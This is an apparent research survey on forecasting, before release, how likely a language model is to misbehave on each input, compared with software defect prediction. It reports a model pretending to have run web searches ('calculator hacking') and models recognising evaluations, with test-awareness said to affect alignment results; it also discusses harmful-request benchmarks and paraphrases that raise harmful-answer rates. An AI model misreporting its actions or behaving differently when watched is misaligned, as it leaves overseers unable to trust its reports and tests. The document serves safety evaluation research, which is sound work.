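# How Well Misbehavior Risk Can Be Predicted for Each Input Before a Model Is Deployed

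## What a per-input risk forecast is, and the precedent of software defect prediction

A per-input risk forecast is an estimate, made before an AI model's release, of the probability that the model will misbehave on one particular input. An input is everything the model receives before it answers, whether a single prompt or a conversation up to the user's latest message. Misbehavior is an answer or action that a stated rule forbids, such as helping with a crime or lying to the user; a merely wrong answer does not count. Testing and review cost money, and a forecast could help developers direct both to the inputs that need them. Software engineers want to predict which pieces of their code contain bugs for the same reason. The nearest precedent for per-input risk forecasts is therefore defect prediction, a research field that has worked on that problem for two decades.

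StrongREJECT is a public set of 313 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. One asks for help with an e-mail that tricks people into revealing their bank details. A developer who sends this request once to an unreleased model and gets a refusal has learned very little, because language models normally generate answers with some randomness, and the next answer may be different. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested all 313 requests on five openly available models that had gone through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single answer to each with the randomness switched off. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of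 the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Input risk

To know the risk of the bank e-mail request is therefore to know a number between 0 and 1. Angell and colleagues call it the "query-risk"; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity the "elicitation probability". The term here is input risk. For an input c,

risk(c) = P[ h(x, c) = 1 ],

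where x is an answer drawn at random from the model's possible answers to c, and h is the grader: the person, classifier or language model that labels an answer 1 for misbehavior and 0 for anything else.

The measured risk depends on the model, the input and the grader. Angell and colleagues used a grader that scores answers in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would not have lowered the measured risk of any request and would probably have raised it for some. Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the true risk is small. If a grader wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, an input with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 will appear to have a risk of about 11 in 10,000.

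Risk also depends on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for the bank e-mail request does not carry over to a paraphrase of it. Even very small risks are worth estimating, because a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

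Predicting misbehavior can mean any of three tasks. The first is estimating the risk of a known input. The developer has both the text and the model, and can sample many answers and count the bad ones. The obstacle is the compute this takes, which better sampling methods can reduce. The second task is identifying which unseen inputs are risky. Nobody can sample answers to every message that users will send, so a forecaster (any procedure that assigns a risk to an input before anyone sees the model's answer) has to use information that takes less compute to obtain, such as the wording of the input. The third task is predicting how the risks will change in the model's next version. The developer then has labels from the old model and needs probabilities for the new one.

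The last two questions have already been studied, though mostly for correct answers and not for misbehavior. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) train separate models, called assessors, to estimate from a question's features whether a language model will answer it correctly, without running the language model on that question. An assessor built for one version needs fresh test results when the provider replaces that version, which happens often. They therefore run the new model on a small set of reference questions and give its pattern of successes to an assessor trained on many earlier models. This worked about as well as an assessor built specifically for the new model on familiar kinds of question, and less well on unfamiliar ones. Success at predicting whether a model can add is no evidence that one can predict whether it will deceive someone.

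A per-input forecast is also more specific than an average rate across inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay recorded conversations through an unreleased OpenAI model to estimate one rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. One kind is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. After GPT-5.4 was released, they measured 35.2 cases of it per 100,000.

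That rate could mean that 35 inputs in every 100,000 set off the behavior every time and the others never do, in which case a good forecaster could identify nearly all of those inputs. It could also mean that every input carries the same 0.035% risk, which would leave a forecaster no riskier inputs to identify.

Jones and colleagues define three measures that help to tell such cases apart:

- Worst-query risk is the highest input risk among n inputs. It is 1 in the concentrated case and 0.00035 in the even one.
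- Behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is 0.035% in the concentrated case and zero in the even one.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one misbehavior when each of n inputs gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Over 100,000 inputs it is practically 1 in both cases.

A forecast is made before the model answers, whereas a grader reads the finished answer. It estimates how likely the model is to misbehave, not how bad the request is. The bank e-mail request is plainly criminal but may carry a tiny risk because the model nearly always refuses it, while an innocent sum may carry a larger risk because it encourages calculator hacking. *ForeSight* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, whatever the prompt looks like. It uses a probe,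 a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, just after the model has produced its first token (a word or piece of a word). This is a borderline case of forecasting because the model has started its answer, though nearly all of it is still to come.

### How defect prediction works

Defect prediction uses data on past code to estimate which files or changes are likely to contain bugs. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as estimating risk rather than finding the bug itself. The predictor marks code as risky, and a human or a test suite then checks it more closely. The older form scores whole files or modules at a single point in time. A newer form, "just-in-time" prediction, scores each commit (a recorded change to the code) when a programmer submits it, while a reviewer can still act on the score.

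*An Experience Report on Defect Modelling in Practice* (Tantithamthavorn and Hassan, 2018) uses version 2.0 of Eclipse, a large programming environment, as its running example. The data set is a table with one row for each of 6,740 files. Thirty-one columns hold metrics such as the number of lines, the number of calls to other methods, the depth of nesting, and McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Another column records whether the file turned out to be defective, and 14.4% of the files did. The analyst fits a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, that estimates the probability of a defect from the metrics, and then tests it on rows not used for fitting. Other data sets also record how much of the code programmers have changed recently, how many people worked on it, and how many bugs it had before.

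The labels are the weak point in defect prediction data. Nobody knows that a change is defective when a programmer makes it, so the label has to be inferred later. This is usually done with a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug, finds the earlier commit that last touched the lines the fix altered, and labels that earlier commit as defective.

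SZZ often flags the wrong commit. The flagged commit may only have renamed a variable on the line that the fix changed, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the code. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer renames a function and forgets to update the code that calls it. The fix changes the call, but the call's history never leads back to the renaming. Nam and colleagues cite an analysis by Herbold and others in which only about half of the commits SZZ flagged were really at fault.

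AI agents have improved the search for the change that caused a bug. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the full history of a project and the details of a fix, and let it search freely. On 79 bugs in Java code it reached an F1 score of 0.771, against 0.696 for the best earlier method. (F1 is 1 for perfect results and falls when changes are wrongly blamed or missed.) When the researchers reviewed the failures, they found that some of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous, although these came from the developers' own statements about what had caused each bug. On a corrected set the score was 0.938, so much of the agent's apparent error came from mistakes in the reference answers.

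Instead of tracing, Nam and colleagues looked for reverts, which are commits that explicitly undo an earlier one. They ran a language model three times on each revert to judge whether it pointed to a real defect, and kept only those where all three runs agreed, which cut 6,257 candidates to 3,164. The labels are cleaner, but they cover a small and perhaps unusual part of all defects.

### From the NASA baseline to the 2025 retrospective

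Much of the field's later work builds on a 2007 paper in which Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank trained defect predictors on code metrics from NASA projects. *Retrospective* (Menzies, 2025) describes the disputes the paper was meant to settle. Through the 1990s, researchers had argued over which metric was best, and some held that code metrics were hardly better than counting lines. The 2007 paper tested this by dropping every metric that did not improve the predictions. Of about three dozen metrics, only two or three remained for each of seven data sets, and no single metric remained for most of them. Yet several weak metrics together predicted defects better than any one alone, and better than the baselines of the time. Menzies therefore recommends collecting whatever metrics are easy to collect and using each project's data to choose which to keep.

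The researchers published their data and scripts and invited others to beat their results. They wrote, "Paradoxically, this paper will be a success if it is quickly superseded." Instead, it became a standard exercise, and by 2016 it was the most cited paper per month in software engineering. Companies also took an interest. Menzies reports that one telecommunications company's model caught 87% of defects while cutting inspection effort by 72%.

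Menzies calls what followed stagnation. Researchers kept testing more elaborate methods on the same few data sets, one of them from 2004, long after better data had become available. As a journal editor, he now rejects without review papers that rely on the data sets he collected in 2005. A public list of harmful requests could become outdated in the same way, with forecasters improving on that list but not on other requests.

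In his retrospective, Menzies concludes that data quality "matters less than you think", a more relaxed view than the work on labels would suggest. He reports that the predictors did not get worse when he and his colleagues deliberately added more of the known data faults to the old data sets. But the faults he names are things like repeated rows and impossible values. Wrong labels do a different kind of damage, because they also corrupt the test that would reveal the problem. The equivalent for misbehavior is a faulty grader, and nothing in the NASA experience suggests that one can ignore it.

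### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| | Defect prediction | Per-input risk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A file or a code change | A prompt or a conversation |
| Failure | A bug | An answer or action that a rule forbids |
| Predictors | Size, complexity, edit history | Wording of the input, the model's activations, behavior of earlier models |
| Source of labels | A later fix and a search for its cause | A grader's verdict on an answer |
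| Typical label error | Blame falls on the wrong change | The grader misjudges the answer |
| An observed frequency | 14.4% of files (Eclipse 2.0) | 0.035% of replies (calculator hacking, GPT-5.4) |

Because of the difference in the last row, methods that work when one file in seven is defective may fail when one reply in 3,000 is bad. Even average rates become hard to estimate when the behavior is very rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the replay method at about one case in 200,000 messages.

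Misbehavior forecasts are easier to check than software defect forecasts in one respect. A developer can run the same input through a model 10,000 times in an afternoon and compare the forecast with the measured frequency of misbehavior, whereas a software team sees only one outcome for each change, perhaps months later. The repetition is necessary because the model's answers are random. If an input with a 10% risk is labeled from a single answer, it will look harmless nine times out of ten.

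Updates are a harder problem. When programmers change a program, most files stay the same, and what was known about them still holds. A new round of training alters the weights that produce every answer, so the risk of every input can change at once, including inputs that nobody had reason to worry about. Training can also introduce new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues report that calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a forecaster trained only on labels from the previous model would have had no examples of it to learn from.

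Finally, a model may react to being inspected, while source code does not. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as either real use or a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. Much of this rested on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions, and the ability to spot a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently in one. More direct evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, which mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to catch misaligned behavior, against 0.018% in real traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A forecaster whose labels all come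 from recognizable tests may therefore learn how the model behaves when tested rather than in real use.

### The terms for scoring a forecast

Researchers in both fields score predictions with the same few quantities. Suppose a forecaster assigns a risk to each of 10,000 inputs and flags those whose risk is above a threshold. The model then answers each input once, and a grader labels the answers. The counts below are invented.

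| | Model misbehaves | Model does not misbehave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs on which the model misbehaves, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those 100 inputs that the forecaster flagged, here 80, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flagged, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs on which the model did misbehave, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. Precision is low because misbehavior is rare, so even a small false positive rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

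All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold. Tantithamthavorn and Hassan compared the F1 scores of four defect predictors on the Eclipse data at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a different predictor scored highest at each. They therefore recommend a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen input that leads to misbehavior above a randomly chosen input that doesn't. In the example there are 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of them that the forecaster orders correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

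A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 2% of the inputs with a forecast of 2% should end in misbehavior. Calibration is separate from ranking. A forecaster that gives every input the base rate of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing what to test. If a forecaster ranks inputs well but states every probability ten times too high, the error doesn't change its AUROC but would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to release the model.

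Because a model's answers are random, some of these scores have a ceiling that they don't have for a fixed piece of code. If 100 of the 10,000 inputs have a true risk of 50% and the other 9,900 have a true risk of 0.5%, sampling one answer to each input will yield about 50 misbehaviors from each group. A forecaster that knew every risk exactly and flagged the 100 dangerous inputs would score around 50% on both precision and recall, and no other forecaster could expect to do better with the same number of flags. These scores would make it look mediocre, and only repeated sampling of answers to the same inputs would show that its forecasts were exactly right.

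## Measuring an input's risk by sampling the model's answers

To check a forecast of an input's risk, we sample many answers to that input and measure the share that the grader labels as misbehavior. This measurement can be inaccurate because some labels are wrong. When misbehavior is rare, a useful measurement also requires far more answers than an ordinary evaluation collects.

### From a rule to a label

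Most grading rules are unclear about answers that help only a little. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (settings for how random a model's answers are). A language model sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance. On average, 24.9% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. Counting partial help as compliance lowered that share to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered the share to 11.4%. A developer therefore has to decide how to classify partial help before measuring risk.

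The labels varied most where the rule was unclear. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Giving a grader a more exact rule has a limited effect on its verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), language-model graders were given a specific safety policy but mostly applied their built-in standards of what is unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several graders often reached opposite verdicts on the same text, and they were worse at spotting unsafe financial advice than violence. A bank that forbids its assistant to recommend particular shares would therefore have to test a grader against that rule, even if the grader is good at spotting violence.

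Safety benchmarks commonly collect one answer per input. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0, Larsen found that a single answer had the same label as the majority of five answers for 90.3% of requests. But a majority label is a poor target for a risk forecast. A request that draws a harmful answer 2 times in 20 has the majority label "refuse", even though its risk is about 10%.

Single answers are still useful for training a forecaster. Each is an unbiased sample of the model's behavior, so a forecaster trained on one answer to each of 100,000 inputs can learn how risk differs between large groups of inputs. But checking the forecast for a particular input requires sampling the model's answer to that input repeatedly.

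### Grader errors when misbehavior is rare

When people have checked graders by hand, they have often found many more false alarms than misses. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, relabeled 500 answers by hand and found that the grader had called 43 harmless answers unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. In all 43, the model refused and then added harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents with a memory of earlier tasks, found 112 false alarms and 2 misses among 855 answers. The rate of unsafe answers was 33.6% by the grader's labels and 20.7% by the human labels.

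Because false alarms matter most when misbehavior is rare, it is tempting to correct for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate how often Pinterest users see forbidden posts, and they face the same problem. If r is the grader's recall and f its false positive rate, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

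When the true rate and f are both 0.1%, about half of everything the grader flags is harmless. Solving for the true rate gives a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

The correction works only if the developer knows f very precisely. Suppose again that an input has a true risk of 1 in 10,000 and that the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, with a recall of 90%. With the correct f, the formula recovers the true risk from the measured rate of 0.109%. If the developer believes f is 0.09%, the formula returns 2.1 in 10,000, and if they believe it is 0.11%, the result is negative. Estimating f to within about 10% takes around 100 observed false alarms, and so around 100,000 hand-labeled harmless answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because r − f is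 then small.

Having people check only the answers that the grader flags takes less work, since few are flagged when misbehavior is rare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much these checks can change a result. Its researchers ran standard attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 answers flagged by StrongREJECT, the grader that Angell and colleagues used with a similar cutoff. People rated 1,437 of the answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, a precision of about 22%. Attacks can distort a model's answers, so this figure does not carry over to plain requests. But four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced set of the same answers, and combining them did not fix the errors. For several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong rating.

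Checking only the answers a grader flags cannot reveal the failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

Defect data contain wrong labels for other reasons. SZZ wrongly identifies some commits as the source of bugs, and some changes are labeled clean only because nobody has found their bugs yet. Sampling more answers from a language model reduces random noise but not the grader's systematic errors, such as consistently misreading a certain kind of refusal.

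Cleaning labels by consensus has the same weakness in both fields. Nam and colleagues' filter required three runs to agree, but all three came from one model and could share a mistake, as the unanimous safety graders did. This matters for forecasting because a forecaster trained and tested on one grader's labels can score well by predicting that grader's mistakes.

### How many answers plain sampling takes

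If an input has risk p, the probability that n answers contain no misbehavior is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one case with 95% probability, a developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If an input has a 1 in 10,000 risk of producing a harmful answer, it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding none in 10,000 answers rules out only risks above about 3 in 10,000. Measuring a risk takes more answers than detecting it. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

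Angell and colleagues had each model answer each of their 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. Repeated sampling uncovered hidden risks and also changed which model looked safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. The order reversed at around 1,000 answers per request. After 10,000, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the requests, and Llama to 74.0%.

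A count of requests with at least one flagged answer is very sensitive to false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the actual false-alarm rate was lower. Only 17.9% of its requests had a flagged answer, which means at most one false alarm in about 50,000 answers if false alarms fall evenly across requests. But Llama's answers may be harder to grade, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy depended on the model. The 74.0% is probably somewhat too high, but finding out by how much would require checking the flagged answers by hand.

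### Importance sampling

Most of those millions of answers were refusals, which say little about a rare event. Importance sampling reduces the waste. The developer draws answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and then gives each answer a weight that corrects for the change. Let p(x | c) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to input c, and let q(x | c) be the same probability for the modified model. From k answers x₁, …, xₖ drawn from the modified model, the estimate is

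estimated risk(c) = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, c) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c),

where h is again the grader's label, 1 or 0.

To see why the weights remove the bias, take the average of one term over all the answers that the modified model could give. Each answer x comes up with probability q(x | c) and contributes h(x, c) × p(x | c) / q(x | c). The two q's cancel, which leaves

Σₓ p(x | c) × h(x, c) = risk(c).

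This holds as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the modified model once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model. Each harmful answer from the modified model then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. Of 500 answers, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is about (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9% of the risk. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

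Real savings are much smaller, because the weights are not equal. The probability of an answer is a product with one factor for each token, so slight differences between the models multiply over hundreds of tokens. A few answers can then have weights large enough to dominate the average. Pushing the modified model further toward misbehavior yields more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. The ideal modified model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does, and its estimates would have no variance. Nobody can build it without already knowing the risk being estimated, so Angell and colleagues search a family of modified models for the one closest to it.

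They report matching the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they can estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two kinds of misbehavior that harmless questions can set off. The savings were larger for flattery, which was rarer. But when they compared the two methods on harmful requests, they left out every request that had produced no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples. Their smallest estimates, which go down to 5 in a trillion, were therefore not checked directly. An unbiased method is right on average over many runs, but a single run can easily miss a kind of harmful answer that the modified model rarely gives, which makes its estimate too low.

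Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than a modified one. They start many answers at once, each with an equal weight, and pause at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by where the model's internal activations suggest they are heading. They copy answers in groups with few and drop some in groups with many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. At the end, they estimate the risk by adding up the weights of the answers that count as misbehavior. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, and a poor grouping only makes it less precise. If the rule defining misbehavior changes, a developer can grade the same answers again, whereas a modified model built for the old rule may rarely produce answers that break the new one.

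Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester often lacks. Neither method searches for risky inputs, which is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies very small models that always pick their most likely next token, to estimate what share of random inputs leads to one particular token. When the true share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, importance sampling over inputs often finds no such input and gives an estimate of exactly zero. Another method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse, and that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer overestimates.

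### What paraphrases do to the risk

A way to measure risk with less compute let Angell and colleagues test how much the risk depends on a request's wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and estimated the risk of every version. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million on one request and 19% on its riskiest paraphrase.

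The highest of 25 noisy risk estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so the researchers checked with plain sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its riskiest paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%. The effect is therefore real, but some of the printed paraphrases change the meaning slightly by dropping a detail or softening an admission of bad intent.

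This limits any forecaster that uses only the meaning of an input, because it has to assign the same risk to every paraphrase. If a request has 26 wordings, 25 with a risk of 1 in a million and one with a risk of 10%, the best single forecast for the group is the average, about 0.4%. That is nearly 4,000 times too high for the 25 low-risk wordings and 26 times too low for the other one. Such a forecaster could still be calibrated over the whole group and learn that some topics are riskier than others. To tell the wordings apart, it would have to use the exact text or the model's reaction to it, as some of the learned predictors in the next section do.

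### From measured inputs to unseen ones

A developer who has measured the risks of some inputs can say something about inputs that nobody has tested, if both come from the same source. Let F(t) be the share of inputs from that source whose risk is at most t. A random input stays at or below t with probability F(t), and n independent inputs all do so with probability F(t)ⁿ. The probability that the worst of them exceeds t is therefore

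1 − F(t)ⁿ.

Suppose one input in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, so that F(0.1) = 0.999. The chance of getting at least one such input is 9.5% in 100 inputs, 63% in 1,000 and 99.995% in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 paraphrases. They estimated F from a random 30% and used it to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easier than predicting risk for a real release, because the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups. The held-out inputs were new wordings of requests already in the 30%.

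The formula also fails above the highest risk in the sample. If none of 1,000 measured inputs has a risk above 1%, the estimate of F(0.01) is exactly 1, and the formula says that no future input will ever exceed 1%. Jones and colleagues fill this gap by extrapolating. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one input in n exceeds. For a broad class of distributions, when n is large,

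−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−b),

where C and b are positive constants. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest risks in the evaluation set and extend it.

For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, a tenfold increase in n cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The power law predicts the same proportional cut for each further tenfold increase. The exponent falls to 2.67 for 10,000 inputs and 1.78 for 100,000, so a developer who has measured no risk above 0.01% would predict risks of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

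To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used small sets of queries to predict the highest risk in much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the risks, not only the highest, underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the power law.

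In most of these tests, risk meant the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. A smaller test came closer to measuring input risk as defined here. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Checking for a keyword is a crude way to grade answers, but the result suggests that the pattern isn't limited to fixed sentences.

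They also tested the forecasts on a practical choice in red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. With a fixed budget, a tester can have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of the 223 comparisons, a modest improvement over the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options' true highest risks differed by more than a factor of 100, and a wrong choice matters little when the options are nearly equal.

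The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, while a popular model handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but nobody has tested it at that scale. They also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Attackers have a strong incentive to send different inputs, and the paraphrase results suggest that a change in how people phrase their requests could also break this assumption. Even a correct extrapolation predicts how high the worst risk will be without identifying the input that carries it.

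*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much depends on the choice of inputs. Its method estimates how often an answer becomes extremely long or repetitive, which is wasteful but breaks no rule. The method works on commercial models because it needs no access to a model's internals. The researchers generate random prompts, keep the tenth that draw the longest answers, vary those to get new prompts that draw answers at least as long, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts drew answers of at least 492 tokens. A tenth of those reached 1,022 tokens, a tenth of those 2,243, and 23% of those the target of 6,000. Multiplying the shares gives a probability of about 2.3 in 10,000 of reaching the target. The procedure took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts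 would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

The random prompts come from the vocabulary of a second, smaller language model. When Eshra and colleagues swapped that model for another, the estimate for the same target changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method would also be harder to apply to misbehavior, because it approaches the rare event in small steps. This is easy with answer length, which every answer has and which varies by degrees, but a yes-or-no grade has no intermediate values. A developer would first need a finer scale of severity on which graders can be trusted.

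## Predicting an input's risk before the model answers

A forecaster that cannot sample the model's answers can use only the text of the input or the model's internal activations as it processes that input.

Most forecasters follow the same recipe. The developer collects inputs with known outcomes, describes each input by a list of numbers called features, and fits a formula that turns the features into a probability. A common choice is logistic regression. For an input c with features f₁(c), …, fₘ(c),

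forecast(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − w₁f₁(c) − … − wₘfₘ(c))).

Training sets b and the weights w₁, …, wₘ so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible. With y = 1 for misbehavior and y = 0 for anything else, it minimizes the total, over all training inputs, of

−y × ln forecast(c) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − forecast(c)).

If 1,000 inputs have the same features and 20 of them led to misbehavior, a forecast of 2% gives the lowest total loss for that group. Yes-or-no labels are therefore enough to train a forecaster that outputs probabilities.

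The method works for any outcome that has a label, but researchers have mostly used it to predict wrong answers or refusals. Neither is the same as misbehavior. For example, a model that doesn't refuse a request may still answer it harmlessly.

| Forecaster | What it reads | What researchers have mainly tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The text of the input | Wrong answers |
| Surprise features | The probability the model gives to each token of the input | Wrong answers |
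| Driving monitor | Camera images | Crashes and road departures in a simulator |
| Probe | The model's activations on the input | Refusals, format errors, successful jailbreaks |
| Self-prediction | The input, read by the model itself | Refusals |
| Tipping formula | Activations, compared with those of sample phrases | Undesirable statements |

### Assessors that read only the text

In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied whether a small assessor, trained on test results, could predict the ordinary errors of much larger language models, mainly to save the cost of running them. They reported that it could reject nearly half of the errors in advance. The value of that result depends on how many successes the assessor also rejects, since rejecting half of all inputs at random would catch half of the errors too.

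*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, cites evidence that people struggle to predict when a language model will be right and that their earlier experiences with the model can bias their predictions.

A model's average score is little help either. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition, but nobody can tell from that figure which problems it will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore describe each question by what it demands of a model. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. They separately score how hard the answer is to guess.

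One example is a classic psychology test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and an assessor used the ratings as input features.

This makes a forecast easy to explain. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than two less transparent kinds of assessor, one based on numerical summaries of the text and the other on a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks. All of these results concern wrong answers.

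Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for traits that affect safety, but misbehavior may not fit the method as well. A question that demands more is harder, so the chance of failure rises with each scale. With harmful requests, the risk may instead be highest at intermediate levels of harm, because a model nearly always refuses the most flagrant requests. A logistic regression with a harm rating as its only feature can't represent this peak, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the rating increases.

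### Unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign

Models tend to do worse on inputs unlike those they learned from, so a forecaster can also measure how surprising an input is. The surprisal of a token tᵢ is

−log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to that token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

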